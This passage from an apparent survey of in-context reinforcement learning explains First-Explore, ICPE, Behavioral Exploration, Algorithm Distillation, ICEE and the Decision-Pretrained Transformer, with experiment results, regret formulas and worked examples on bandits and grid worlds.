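A Dark Treasure-Room is a variant of the 9 × 9 Dark Room, with nine steps per episode and ten episodes per block. It has eight objects in random cells instead of one goal, with values drawn uniformly between −4 and 2. The agent collects an object's value by stepping on it, once per episode, and the objects return after each reset. An object is worth −1 on average, but a third of them are positive, and these average 1. If the agent steps on a new object and, when its value is positive, returns to it in n later episodes, the expected total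 is −1 + n/3. This is above zero only if the agent can return successfully in more than three of the at most nine remaining episodes. In the easier version, all values lie between 0 and 2, so stepping on a new object never lowers the agent's total.

The comparison includes two more agents trained on total reward. VariBAD learns an explicit estimate of which task it faces. HyperX adds a bonus for visiting new states, and this bonus shrinks to zero by the end of training.

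| Agent | Bandit, first arm pays 0.5 | Bandit, first arm pays 0 | Treasure-Room, values −4 to 2 | Treasure-Room, values 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 128.4 | 2.0 | 11.1 |
| RL² | 56.1 | 117.9 | 0.2 | 7.2 |
| VariBAD | not reported | not reported | 0.2 | 9.6 |
| HyperX | not reported | not reported | −0.2 | 7.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 123.3 | 122.7 | – | – |
| UCB | 116.8 | 116.1 | – | – |

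Raising the first arm's reward from 0 to 0.5 cut RL²'s total reward by more than half, even though the change can only increase the reward available. Four of its five training runs pulled only the first arm and earned exactly 50, and the fifth earned about 80. An agent that knew all the means would earn about 149. Regret, the shortfall from that total, was about 21 for First-Explore, 26 for Thompson sampling and 93 for RL². First-Explore earned close to nothing per pull for about the first ten pulls, then its rewards rose sharply to near-optimal.

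In the harder Treasure-Room, RL² and VariBAD learned to stand almost still. HyperX moved more, but mostly over cells it had already visited, and training it ten times longer did not help. First-Explore explored for two episodes and then exploited, for a total of 2.0. An agent that explored perfectly in the first episode and only exploited after that would average at most 1.78, because nine new cells contain 8/9 of an object on average and each object is worth −1 + 9/3 = 2 over the block. In a milder version, where exploring became worthwhile after a little more than one revisit, First-Explore scored 4.4 and the other agents scored only 0.4 to 0.8.

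First-Explore also led in the easier versions, where exploring sacrifices no reward. Some of its advantage must therefore come from other differences between the agents. For example, First-Explore used a transformer and its own training method, while RL² used a recurrent network and standard reinforcement learning. RL²'s drop in performance between the two bandits is better evidence for the proposed mechanism, because only the first arm's payout changed.

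Norman and Clune also tested mazes in which the agent navigates by 15 distance readings. Each of three goals gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and −1 otherwise. The agent can reach one goal in each of four episodes. RL² and VariBAD learned to turn on the spot and scored 0. First-Explore scored 0.47, against an upper limit of 0.64.

### What First-Explore leaves out

First-Explore doesn't learn to plan its search over several episodes, because training scores an exploring episode only by the exploiting episode that follows. One such plan is to sweep Dark Room in four blocks, one per episode. A spiral from the centre visits as many new cells in the first episode, but the agent then has to cross the explored area again in every later one. First-Explore's training doesn't favour the sweep over the spiral. Norman and Clune suggest crediting an exploring episode with rewards from all later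 exploiting episodes.

The switch from exploring to exploiting after k episodes is also fixed, so an agent that happens to find the best treasure in its first episode still explores in its second.

Outside simulations, a more serious problem is that the exploring policy has no incentive to avoid harm. Norman and Clune give the example of a kitchen robot that tries out dangerous mistakes while learning a recipe. A penalty in the reward would hardly restrain the robot, because the exploring policy's training ignores the reward earned in its own episodes. They propose adding a separate safety penalty to that policy's objective.

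### In-Context Pure Explorer

In pure exploration, reward during the search doesn't matter. A laboratory screening materials, for example, wants to identify the best one in few tests and loses nothing if most of the samples are poor. The standard bandit version is best-arm identification, in which the agent must find the arm with the highest mean reward, either in as few pulls as possible for a required accuracy or as accurately as possible within a fixed number of pulls.

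A rule with low cumulative regret is not ideal for this. Let r_n be the gap between the best arm's mean and the expected mean of the arm that the agent recommends after n pulls. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* gives the bound

r_n ≥ exp(−C · R_n)

where R_n is the cumulative regret and C a positive constant. If R_n grows only logarithmically, r_n can't shrink faster than a power of n, because the agent has rarely pulled the worse arms and knows little about them. Pulling all arms equally makes r_n shrink exponentially. This advantage may need many pulls to appear: *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) shows that for small or moderate n, rules with low cumulative regret can still recommend better arms.

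*In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (Russo, Welch and Pacchiano, 2025) describes In-Context Pure Explorer (ICPE), which learns pure exploration from sampled tasks using two transformers. The inference network takes the record so far and outputs a probability for each possible answer. It is trained on the correct answers, which the simulator supplies. The query policy chooses what to try next. It is trained with DQN, the value-prediction method described in the previous section, but its reward comes from the inference network rather than the arms.

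With a fixed number of queries, the query policy's only reward comes at the end and equals the probability that the inference network gives to its most likely answer. If the aim is to reach a required accuracy, the policy can also choose to stop. Each query then gives a reward of −1, and stopping gives λ times that probability. If λ is 20, one last query is worthwhile only if it raises that probability by more than 5 percentage points on average. Training raises λ while the share of correct answers is below the target, which lengthens the search, and lowers λ while the share is above it.

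### Best-arm identification and generalised search

On bandits with noisy rewards and a target of 90% correct answers, ICPE needed about 8 pulls with 4 arms and about 22 with 14 arms, and was right about 91% of the time. Established methods such as Track-and-Stop took more pulls but were also right more often. The comparison isn't quite even, because Track-and-Stop is designed to reach the required accuracy on every bandit, while ICPE's target is an average over the training distribution. ICPE could also learn during training that the best arm always led by a minimum gap. When Russo and colleagues drew test bandits from moderately different distributions, ICPE's accuracy stayed between 88% and 92%, and the number of pulls hardly changed.

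An ablation tested whether a separate query policy is needed. Without one, the agent always pulled the arm to which the inference network gave the highest probability of being best, and stopped at 90% confidence. It needed few pulls on average, but some searches ran very long, and accuracy fell below the target when there were many arms.

The query policy can also learn to follow clues. In one set of bandits, some arms are never the best, but their rewards encode which arm to look at next, and the last of these arms points to the best one. In a ten-armed example with two such clues, ICPE pulled the first, and its reward of 0.4 pointed to arm 4. Arm 4 gave a reward of 0.9, which pointed to arm 9. ICPE then stopped and chose arm 9 as the best without pulling it. When the chain of clues was longer, ICPE learned to sample arms at random until it found a clue, then follow the chain from there.

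In generalised search, the possible queries and the possible answers can differ. ICPE learned binary search from feedback on only whether the hidden number was higher or lower than its query. It always found the right number among 256 within 8 queries, the optimal worst case. In a 6 × 6 grid room with four doors, two hidden clues together identify the correct door. ICPE gave the right answer in 95% of episodes after about 14 steps. In one recorded run, it collected both clues and then left through the nearest door, because it was scored only on its final answer and not on collecting the reward behind the correct door.

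ICPE did less well on larger problems in which pulling one arm may also reveal the payouts of others. With 5 arms and 25 pulls, it beat every comparison method on three types of these problems. With 10 arms and 50 pulls, it was best on none of them, and on one it found the best arm in 51% of cases, against 62% for uniform sampling. Russo and colleagues suspect that working out which early queries helped becomes too hard over long searches. ICPE also requires a finite set of possible answers and a simulator that provides the correct one.

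### Behavioral Exploration

A robot often has no simulator or reward to learn from, but it may have recordings of people performing tasks. In *Behavioral Exploration*, Wagenmaker, Zhou and Levine (2025) use such recordings to train a policy that tries behaviours not yet in its context.

Plain imitation copies the demonstrators' habits along with their skills. If they reach for the left cup 90% of the time and for the right cup 10% of the time, an imitator needs ten attempts on average before it first tries the right one. Behavioral Exploration adds two inputs to the imitator: a history of visited states, and a number for how much of the environment that history and the rest of the demonstration cover together. When there are finitely many states, this coverage is

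cov = 1 / Σ_s 1/(N_s + λ)

where N_s counts the visits to state s and λ is now a small constant that prevents division by zero. Take two states, λ = 1 and one earlier visit to the left cup. A second visit there gives a coverage of 0.75, while a visit to the right cup gives 1. Among demonstrations with this history and a coverage of 1, the next move is always to the right cup, however rare it is overall. In use, the robot puts its own past attempts in the history and asks for high coverage.

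On 90 simulated manipulation tasks, with the robot not told which task to perform, this method needed a third to a half as many attempts as plain imitation. On a real robot arm that had to touch both of two objects within five attempts, Wagenmaker and colleagues report roughly 40% more successes than with plain imitation or with OpenVLA, a much larger general-purpose robot model, though they ran only 24 trials per method. Exploration depended on the context. In a simulated maze, the agent explored widely when it saw its own past states, but stayed mostly in the centre when the history contained only the starting point.

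The method is limited to behaviours found in the demonstrations, and it covers only exploration. A hidden task counted as solved if the robot completed it once, so the robot never had to recognise its success and repeat it.

### The price of separation in regret

ICPE can also collect reward by committing to the arm it has identified as best. Russo and colleagues tested this explore-then-commit variant on a five-armed bandit in which one arm's payout encodes the best arm. It had lower cumulative regret than UCB and Thompson sampling, but neither of those algorithms could decode the payout, so the result mainly shows the value of training on such bandits. A fairer test of separating exploration from exploitation would compare ICPE with a single agent trained on reward in the same bandits.

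Theoretical results suggest that separating exploration from exploitation increases regret on ordinary bandits. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016) proved in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* that exploring first and exploiting afterwards is necessarily suboptimal for two arms with normally distributed rewards. With unit variance and an unknown gap Δ between the means, *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) gives a long-run regret of at least (4/Δ) ln T for such strategies. The best rules that mix exploring and exploiting achieve (2/Δ) ln T.

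The factor of two arises because pulling the better arm yields both reward and information. An agent that commits permanently to one arm must first reduce its chance of choosing the wrong arm to about 1/T. If it pulls both arms equally, this takes about 4 ln T / Δ² pulls of each. A mixed rule pulls the better arm most of the time, so it learns that arm's mean almost exactly without losing reward. Only the worse arm's mean then remains uncertain, and about 2 ln T / Δ² pulls of it are enough.

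This applies to long horizons, so it doesn't contradict First-Explore's lead over Thompson sampling across 100 pulls on a familiar distribution. There, separating the stages helped the network learn a good strategy at all, which can matter more than a factor of two in the regret of an ideal strategy. Separate stages are also practical when results arrive slowly. In a clinical trial, doctors can't wait for each patient's outcome before treating the next, but with separate stages they need the outcomes only when they switch from exploring to exploiting. *Double Explore-then-Commit* (2020) keeps this advantage and aims to remove the extra regret by adding a second round of exploring and committing.

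## Algorithm Distillation: imitating the record of another agent's learning

Most of the agents in the last two sections learned to explore by practising on the training tasks. Algorithm Distillation (AD) uses recordings instead. Laskin and colleagues ran ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms on many tasks, saved everything the algorithms did while learning, and trained a transformer to predict the next action in these records. The transformer did not act in any environment during training, and its objective did not include reward, but it still improved by trial and error on new tasks. This was the first demonstration of in-context reinforcement learning from offline imitation (imitating a fixed set of recordings).

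### Training on learning histories

A learning history is the full record of one algorithm learning one task, from its first clumsy episodes to its last competent ones. In AD, the recorded algorithm is called the source. Laskin and colleagues used UCB as the source for bandits. For the other tasks they used DQN and A3C, two standard algorithms that adjust a neural network's weights. They collected 2,000 histories for the grid worlds and 4,000 for a 3D maze.

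The transformer then learns to predict each recorded action from what came before it. Its loss is

L(θ) = − Σ_n Σ_t log π_θ( a_t | h_t, o_t )

where n runs over the learning histories, t runs over the steps of each history, and h_t is the record before step t. Giving the recorded action a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and giving it 0.1 adds 2.30. Rewards appear only in the record, as inputs. Full histories are too long for the transformer, so each training example is a window of consecutive steps that spans several episodes.

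The case for AD depends on the source agent continuing to improve. Suppose the source reaches the goal in 20%, 30% and 40% of its attempts in three successive stretches of training. A model that copies the average behaviour in the window will predict a 30% success rate for the next stretch, when the true rate is closer to 50%. Laskin and colleagues argue that to predict well, the model has to infer the source's current policy from the window and work out how the source will have improved on it.

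The loss rewards this more strongly when the source agent improves more within one window. Four consecutive episodes from a history of 2,000 cover only 0.2% of the training, and the policy may hardly change in that time.

### A bandit with the odds reversed

The first test was a bandit with 10 arms and 100 pulls. The odd-numbered arms were more likely to give a reward 95% of the time in training, and the even-numbered arms were at test. Laskin and colleagues call this the "Adversarial Bandit", but the name refers only to the shift in the task distribution, not to an opponent.

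AD and RL² both did well on tasks from the training distribution. After the distribution shift, AD still scored nearly as well as UCB, while RL² did not adapt. RL² learns whatever earns reward on the training tasks, which includes preferring odd arms.

A derivation by Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, helps to explain why AD held up. Given a record x_t, a perfect imitator chooses its action with probability

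π*(a_t | x_t) = Σ_M P(M | x_t) · P(a_t | x_t, M)

The first factor is the probability that the record comes from task M. The second is the probability that the source would choose a_t in that task after that record. Ma and colleagues describe this as posterior sampling over tasks. But UCB chooses arms using only the record, so the second factor is the same for every task. Since the task probabilities add up to 1, the perfect imitator is UCB itself, whatever the mix of odd and even arms in training. A real transformer only approximates the perfect imitator, and its training included some tasks with good even arms.

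### Dark Room, Key-to-Door and Watermaze

Laskin and colleagues also tested AD on four navigation problems:

- Dark Room is the 9 × 9 grid with one hidden goal described earlier.
- Its hard version has 17 × 17 cells and gives a single reward per episode for reaching the goal.
- In Key-to-Door, the agent has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, each worth a reward of 1, which makes 81² = 6,561 possible tasks.
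- Watermaze is a 3D maze with a hidden platform, which the agent navigates from images.

On the three grid worlds, AD's final returns matched those of RL², which had trained for a billion steps in the environments. On Watermaze, AD's final return came within 13% of RL²'s.

AD showed some improvement with a context of about one episode, but needed two to four episodes for near-optimal results. It also needed many training tasks. On Key-to-Door, models trained on 18 tasks or fewer did not improve on new tasks. Those trained on 37 to 151 tasks improved a little, and the best ones were trained on 1,212 or 2,424. A recurrent network trained the same way also learned in context, though less well than the transformer.

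These results concern returns after a long search. The grid-world tests ran for 1,000 episodes, while perfect planning finds the goal of the ordinary Dark Room within four episodes. An agent can therefore search poorly and still reach a high final return, provided it remembers the goal once it finds it.

### Why imitating an expert fails

Laskin and colleagues also tried expert distillation, which trains the same transformer, with the same long context, on recordings of agents that had already finished learning. It performed poorly on the bandit. In Dark Room, its hard version and Watermaze, its returns stayed flat or fell. It improved slightly on Key-to-Door, where the agent starts each episode in a random cell and sometimes lands near the key. A long context is therefore not enough for the transformer to learn in context if its training data doesn't show agents learning.

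The reason is that experts never search. In their recordings of Dark Room, every episode goes straight to the goal, so the model has no examples of what to do after a failure. The second factor in the formula above now depends on the task, because the expert already knows where the goal is. This causes another problem when the model acts on its own. Experts go left only when the goal is on the left, so if the model guesses and goes left first, it treats its own move as evidence that the goal is on the left.

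In a second experiment, Laskin and colleagues filled the context with part of a source algorithm's history, taken from anywhere between near-random and near-expert play. Expert distillation improved slightly and then stayed at about the level of the play it was shown. AD kept improving until it was close to optimal, and it got there sooner when the recorded play was better.

### Learning faster than the source

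AD also needed fewer episodes than its source. In the grid worlds, this is partly because A3C ran 100 copies of the agent in parallel, all contributing to one network. Each recording follows a single copy, which also benefits from the other 99 copies' experience. The recording therefore shows much faster progress than one agent could make alone, and AD imitates this progress.

To test the effect without parallel copies, Laskin and colleagues trained A3C with one agent on 2,048 Key-to-Door tasks, for 2,000 episodes each. They kept every tenth episode and trained AD on the shortened histories of 200 episodes. AD again learned much faster than the source. In the main experiments, the source ended up performing slightly better, although it needed a separate network for each task.

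### The objection that AD imitates a beginner

Sceptics have proposed a simpler explanation for the grid-world results, in which the model does not need a general learning algorithm. The 81 Dark Room tasks differ only in the position of the goal, so a single rewarded episode reveals everything the agent needs to know. The model could estimate from its context how competent the recorded agent is and act like an agent at that stage. It would explore by imitating a beginner's wandering while the context contained only failures, then return to the rewarded cell once the context included a success.

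AD's speed may seem to count against this, because an agent that copies each stage of its source should be as slow as the source. A small calculation shows why it need not be. Suppose the source reaches the goal in 5% of episodes in the first half of its training and in 95% in the second half, and the imitator sees only the previous episode. If that episode failed, it comes from the first half with probability 0.95. The imitator then mostly plays like a beginner, and finds the goal about once in 20 episodes. If the previous episode succeeded, it comes from the second half with probability 0.95, and it also shows where the goal is. The imitator's chance of success jumps to

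0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.90

One lucky episode is enough for this jump. The imitator makes it after 20 episodes on average, while a source that trains for 1,000 episodes takes 500. The same calculation suggests why AD needs several episodes of context. The imitator still fails about one time in ten, and with a one-episode window it then has to search for the goal again, so in the long run it reaches the goal in only about a third of episodes. With a longer window, earlier successes remain in context after a failure.

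Keeping only every tenth episode also makes progress in the data faster, so the second speed experiment doesn't show which explanation is right either. The results with partial recordings also fit both explanations, since an imitator shown a more advanced stage has fewer stages left to go through.

The bandit result is better evidence that the model learned an algorithm. UCB applies the same rule from the first pull to the last, rather than getting better at searching with practice. To score nearly as well as UCB after the shift, the model must have learned to respond to the rewards in its context and not rely only on patterns in its training tasks. But the score alone doesn't show which rule the model learned, because other sensible rules also do well on bandits.

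### How to tell the explanations apart

To tell the explanations apart, researchers can test the model on records for which the explanations predict different actions. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) describe a procedure for this in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction*. Before looking at the model, they choose a set of candidate rules and search for the records on which those candidates disagree most. They then measure the distance between the model's action probabilities and those of each candidate. If the model is within ε of one candidate and all candidates are more than 2ε apart, that candidate is the closest one. The procedure identifies which candidate best describes the model's behaviour, but not the computation inside the network.

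For the bandit, one could use a record in which arm A gave a reward on 25 of 50 pulls and arm B on 2 of 5. Over a horizon of 100 pulls, UCB gives A a score of 0.93 and B a score of 1.76, so it pulls B. A greedy rule pulls A, and a model that pulls each arm as often as the recorded agent did also pulls A about 10 times out of 11.

In Dark Room, one could fill the context with failed episodes that cover only the left half of the room. A model that has learned to search should then go right, while one that copies a beginner should wander regardless of where the earlier episodes went, or even prefer the left, where the recorded agent spent its time. Laskin and colleagues measured returns, and where the agent searched can't be inferred from returns. They found that the transformer's attention, the weight it gives to each earlier input, was spread over several past episodes, but this fits both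 explanations because a model also has to attend to earlier episodes to remember a goal.

### Learning histories without a learner

Zisman and colleagues generated the training data without a learning algorithm. They made a demonstrator that knows the goal choose random actions with probability ε, and lowered ε step by step from 1 to 0 so that the record looks like that of an improving agent. A transformer trained on such records improved in context on new goals in Dark Room and Key-to-Door.

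These records contain no learning rule for the transformer to recover. It only needs to infer the goal and the current noise level, which is very close to the simpler explanation of AD. The result shows that a transformer can improve in these grid worlds without imitating a real learner, though it doesn't prove that the simpler explanation holds for the original AD.

In a second experiment the noise never fell to zero, so even the best play in the data was poor. The transformer outperformed it, with a return of 14.08 against 6.36 in Dark Room, 1.74 against 1.0 in Key-to-Door and 0.92 against 0.52 in Watermaze. Copying the best recorded stage exactly would not produce these returns. The transformer may have done better by filtering out the noise. With five actions and ε = 0.5, the demonstrator still makes its intended move 60% of the time and each other move 10% of the time, so a model that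 favours the most likely action will make fewer mistakes than the demonstrator.

### ICEE

AD trains on the histories of slow learners, and its agents can take hundreds of episodes to solve a task. In *In-Context Exploration-Exploitation for Reinforcement Learning*, Dai, Tomasi and Ghiassian (2024) aimed to reduce this to tens of episodes. Their method, ICEE, doesn't need learning histories. Its grid-world training data come from a policy that knows the goal but makes a random proportion of wrong moves in each episode, and the good and bad episodes appear in no particular order.

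The main change in ICEE is an input that labels each episode 1 if its return exceeds that of every earlier episode in the sequence, and 0 otherwise. In training, the model learns which actions go with each label. At test time, the label is always 1, so the model chooses actions typical of an episode that sets a new record. After several failures in Dark Room, such an episode has to reach a goal in a cell the agent hasn't yet visited, so the label directs the search towards those cells. A second input gives the reward still to come within the episode, and at test time ICEE draws it from a distribution tilted towards high values.

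ICEE also corrects for the data-collecting policy's bias toward certain actions by dividing each recorded action's weight by the policy's probability of choosing it. Suppose the policy goes left two thirds of the time and right one third. With five possible actions, each move starts with a weight of 0.2, so a left move gets 0.2 ÷ 2/3 = 0.3 and a right move gets 0.2 ÷ 1/3 = 0.6. Both directions then have the same total weight, and any preference between them comes from the returns.

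Dai and colleagues gave their agents 50 episodes in Dark Room and 20 in Key-to-Door, and ICEE solved most tasks well within these limits. Plain AD, trained on the same unordered data, performed slightly worse than the policy that had collected it. When Dai and colleagues sorted the episodes from worst to best, AD went through the stages in order and solved the tasks towards the end. The sceptics' explanation predicts this behaviour, although here the data contained no learner to imitate.

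The methods differed most clearly in a Dark Room whose training data had a strong bias to the left, while all test goals were on the right. The sorted version of AD copied the bias and failed. ICEE explored the right side and did clearly better than a version without the correction. Outside grid worlds, ICEE searched for the lowest of 1,024 points on a surface about as efficiently as a standard statistical method, and ran much faster.

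ICEE does not require recording thousands of learners, but its grid-world data still depend on a policy with access to the goal. Such a policy is easy to write for a simulated room but may not exist for a real problem.

### Filtering the histories

Other work keeps the learning histories and tries to avoid copying their faults. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025) adds planning: the transformer also learns to predict how the environment will respond, and uses these predictions to choose better actions than the source would. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, leave the model alone and change the data. They score each history by

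U = (mean return + highest return − lowest return) / (2 R_max) + λ (1 − average drop / R_max)

where R_max is the highest return available in the task, and the average drop is taken over the episodes that did worse than the one before. The first term measures improvement and the second stability.

For example, if R_max is 10 and λ is 1, a history with returns of 0, 4, 2 and 8 scores 0.575 + 0.8 = 1.375. A random agent's history with returns of 0, 1, 0 and 1 scores 0.075 + 0.9 = 0.975. The filter then draws histories until the dataset is back to its original size, so good histories can appear several times. The probability of drawing a history rises from 0 for the worst score in a task to 1 for the best.

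Chen and colleagues tested the filter on clean data and on data in which 30% of the recorded agents acted at random. The table gives the increase in AD's mean return.

| Environment | Clean data | 30% random agents |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 25.1% | 90.7% |
| Permuted Dark Room | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Large Dark Room | 3.2% | 13.8% |
| Key-to-Door | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Average | 8.8% | 27.8% |

The ordinary Dark Room accounts for most of both averages. Without it, the average gain with random agents would be about 7%. On eight simulated robot-arm tasks, the gain for AD ranged from −0.4% to 43.5% and averaged 11.7%.

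In principle, the score can favour a history that contains no learning. A history with a return of 10 in every episode would score 1.5, more than the improving history above, although training on it would amount to expert distillation. This hardly matters when every source starts from scratch, as it did here. Run and Ding raise a related concern about tasks that change midway, where a sudden drop in return may mark the moment when old results stop being valid. They recommend that filters keep such moments, but the stability term penalises them.

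### Remembering more than the window holds

The context window still limits AD. Ma and colleagues show this with a bandit task where 50 pulls are followed by a delay of meaningless steps and then 50 more pulls. After the delay, the earlier results have dropped out of a short-window AD model's context, so it explores the arms again. A model with a long window handles a delay of 50 steps, the length it trained on, but does much worse with delays of 100 or 200.

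Recurrent Algorithm Distillation adds a second transformer that compresses older steps into a fixed number of memory vectors. Whenever the context window fills up, this transformer updates the memory, and only the most recent steps stay in the window in full. The agent matched UCB at delays of 100 and 200 steps, using about 16% as much computation per action as the long-window model. It also outperformed Algorithm Distillation in Dark Room and Key-to-Door. Training is harder because the learning signal must pass back through a chain of memory updates.

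### Vintix

The experiments so far used a separate model for each kind of environment. In *Vintix*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025) trained a single 300-million-parameter AD model on 87 tasks from four domains: simulated walking bodies, robot arms, two-handed manipulation and industrial control. Recording real learners for all these tasks would have taken a lot of computation, so they adapted the fading-noise method of Zisman and colleagues to continuous movements. They blended random and expert actions, rather than switching between them, and gradually reduced the random part. The model's context held 8,192 steps.

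Vintix started each training task with an empty context and improved over successive episodes to nearly the demonstrators' level. It did almost as well when Polubarov and colleagues changed gravity by 10% or made the simulated medium more viscous, but it needed more episodes to adapt.

Entirely new tasks were much harder. Vintix reached 47% of the demonstrator's score at unlocking a door and 31% at opening one inward with two hands. It was no better than random at picking an object from a bin, and worse than random at handling a kettle. Polubarov and colleagues note that earlier studies used many more tasks even for toy problems. AD's results on Key-to-Door support the explanation that Vintix had too few training tasks, since 37 to 151 tasks produced only weak learning there, even though those tasks were much more alike than the 87 in Vintix.

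In the successor, *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) replaced AD with the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which learns to predict the best action instead of the source's next one. They trained it on 209 tasks from ten domains and tested it on 46 others. In eight domains, it did about as well with an empty context as with expert demonstrations. This need not mean that it explores well, because some of the tasks may require little exploration. On the training tasks in several domains, it already performed close to the demonstrators' level in its first episode. In the other two test domains, both involving robotic manipulation, it did worse without demonstrations, and Polubarov and colleagues conclude that its ability to explore at test time is still limited.

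## Decision-Pretrained Transformer: predicting the best action from past interactions

Lee, Xie and colleagues introduced the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. DPT learns to predict the best action, whereas Algorithm Distillation (AD) learns to predict what a learning agent did next. DPT's training data need not contain learning histories or examples of good exploration, yet the trained model explores new tasks.

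### Training and deployment

Each training example consists of a set of interactions D from one task, a query state s in the same task, and the optimal action a* in that state. In Dark Room, D holds 100 steps of a random agent, s is a random cell, and a* is the next move on a direct route to the goal. A bandit has only one state, so a* is simply the best arm. The developers know the goal or the payout rates and can compute a*, but the model sees only D and s. Its loss is

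L(θ) = − E[ Σ_j log π_θ( a* | s, D_j ) ]

where D_j contains the first j interactions and the expectation E runs over the training examples. The label is the same for every j, so the model has to predict the best action from a few interactions as well as from many.

In a new task, the agent runs this loop with fixed weights:

1. Start with an empty D.
2. At each step, compute the action probabilities for the current state and D, and draw an action from them.
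3. At the end of the episode, add its interactions to D and begin the next episode.

In a bandit, every pull is an episode, so the dataset D grows after each pull. In a grid world, D stays the same until the reset, so an agent that steps on the goal can't use the goal's location until the next episode. The model can also work from a ready-made dataset, in which case it takes the most probable action without exploring.

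### Why predicting the best action leads to exploration

Suppose that among the training tasks that fit a certain record D, arm A is best in 70% and arm B in 30%. If the model gives A a probability of q, its expected loss is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

This is lowest at q = 0.7, where it is 0.61. At q = 0.99 it is 1.39, because the model is then badly wrong in 30% of cases. Training therefore pushes the output towards the true probability that each arm is best. In general, the best possible prediction is

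π*(a | s, D) = Σ_M P(M | D) · P(a is optimal in s | M)

where M runs over the tasks. Posterior sampling draws a task from P(M | D) and takes the best action for that task, so it chooses each action with exactly this probability. An agent that draws its actions from a perfect predictor's output is therefore doing posterior sampling, without ever listing the possible tasks.

The draw is essential. Suppose that A always gives a reward of 0.5, while B has a 0.3 probability of being an arm that gives 1 on every pull and otherwise gives 0 on every pull. The table compares the expected regret of three agents.

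| Agent | 3 pulls | 10 pulls | 1,000 pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the likelier arm | 0.45 | 1.50 | 150 |
| Samples from the probabilities | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Tries B first | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The first agent always pulls A, which reveals nothing about B, so its probabilities stay at 0.7 and 0.3. The second agent takes 3.3 pulls on average to try B, and then knows which arm is better.

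The third agent plans ahead, which an agent can learn to do when it is trained on reward over the whole block. Its regret is half that of posterior sampling, which tries an action only if it might be the best one, regardless of what the pull would reveal. In the eleven-armed bandit of Wang and colleagues, the informative arm is never the best, so it never appears as a label. A perfect DPT would therefore never pull it, even though pulling it first yields far more reward.

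### The posterior-sampling theorem

Lee and colleagues proved that DPT's behaviour in any task has the same distribution as that of posterior sampling, if posterior sampling uses the training distribution as its prior and three conditions hold:

- The model's predictions match the true probabilities exactly, for every possible input.
- The agent that collected the interactions chose its actions using only what it had observed, without hidden knowledge of the task.
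- In tasks with several steps per episode, the model also reads the states it has visited and the actions it has taken so far in the current episode.

The second condition excludes experts, whose moves reveal the task. If it holds, a perfect predictor makes the same predictions regardless of which agent collected the data, as long as the same records can occur.

The third condition is needed because posterior sampling draws one task per episode and acts on it until the reset. The standard DPT, which Lee and colleagues used in their experiments, draws a new action at every step, independently of the last. Suppose the goal is at either the left or the right end of a corridor, five steps from the start. Posterior sampling picks an end and walks there in five steps. A DPT without the extra input goes left or right at random each time and needs 25 steps on average to reach either end. With the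 extra input, the agent treats a first step to the left as evidence that the goal is on the left, so it keeps going. Treating their own actions as evidence misled the expert imitators in the previous section, but this agent does so only until the end of the episode, when it clears its list of moves and judges the task by the rewards.

For tasks with S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and at most 1 reward per step on average, the theorem gives a bound on DPT's average regret after K episodes:

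E[R_K] ≤ Õ( C · H^(3/2) · S · √(A·K) )

The symbol Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. C is an upper limit on how many times more likely a task can be in testing than in training. The bound grows with √K, so regret is sublinear in K.

The bound is very loose for small problems. In the 10 × 10 Dark Room, with C = 1 and the hidden factors left out, it is about 224,000 × √K. No agent can lose more than 100 per episode, so the bound is uninformative until about 5 million episodes, but the experiments ran for 40 episodes. The bound also doesn't cover goals that never occur in training, because C is infinite for them. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) treats DPT as a special case of a broader theory, which the next section covers.

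### Gaussian and linear bandits

Lee and colleagues trained a small four-layer transformer on five-armed bandits. Each arm's mean payout was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each pull added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The training interactions came from random choices that favoured some arms over others to varying degrees.

DPT's cumulative regret over 500 pulls in new bandits matched that of UCB and Thompson sampling. DPT stayed competitive when the noise was larger or smaller than in training, and when payouts were 0 or 1 instead of continuous. These changes affect how noisy each pull is, but they don't introduce differences between arms of a kind the model had not seen.

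A second model learned from records biased towards the best arm, which breaks the theorem's second condition. Given a fixed dataset, it behaved like a cautious rule that picks the arm with the highest lower confidence bound. It did well when the test records were biased in the same way, because an arm that an expert pulls often is probably good.

In a linear bandit, each arm has a fixed list of features, and its mean payout is a weighted sum of these features, with weights that differ from task to task. The experiment used ten arms with two features each. Without noise, pulling two suitable arms would be enough to work out the mean payouts of all ten. Ordinary Thompson sampling treats the arms as unrelated, so it has to learn about each one separately.

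Lee and colleagues collected the training records with this ordinary Thompson sampling and did not give DPT the features. Over 200 pulls, DPT's regret was much lower than Thompson sampling's and close to that of LinUCB, a version of UCB that uses the features. A perfect AD model trained on the same records would only have reproduced Thompson sampling. DPT could do better because its labels were each task's best arm, which let it learn how the payouts of different arms are related. The features were the same in all training and test tasks, so DPT could learn these relations during training and store them in its weights.

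For this setting, Lee and colleagues derived a regret bound of order d√K, where d is the number of features. This bound does not depend on the number of arms, while the usual bound for Thompson sampling without the features grows with the square root of that number.

### Dark Room with unseen goals

In Dark Room, Lee and colleagues trained DPT on 80 goals and tested it on the other 20. When the context held a random agent's record, with an average reward of 1.1, DPT collected 61.5 in an episode. An agent that knew the goal would collect about 92. If the record included a visit to the goal, DPT went straight there. AD did worse with random records because it learns to improve somewhat on the play in its context rather than jump to the best policy.

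Starting from an empty context, DPT solved the tasks faster than AD on average. It also reached a higher final return than RL², which had four episodes to adapt. In another version, the goal stayed in one corner but the effects of the five actions were shuffled. DPT reached a near-optimal return within an episode of working out the new controls.

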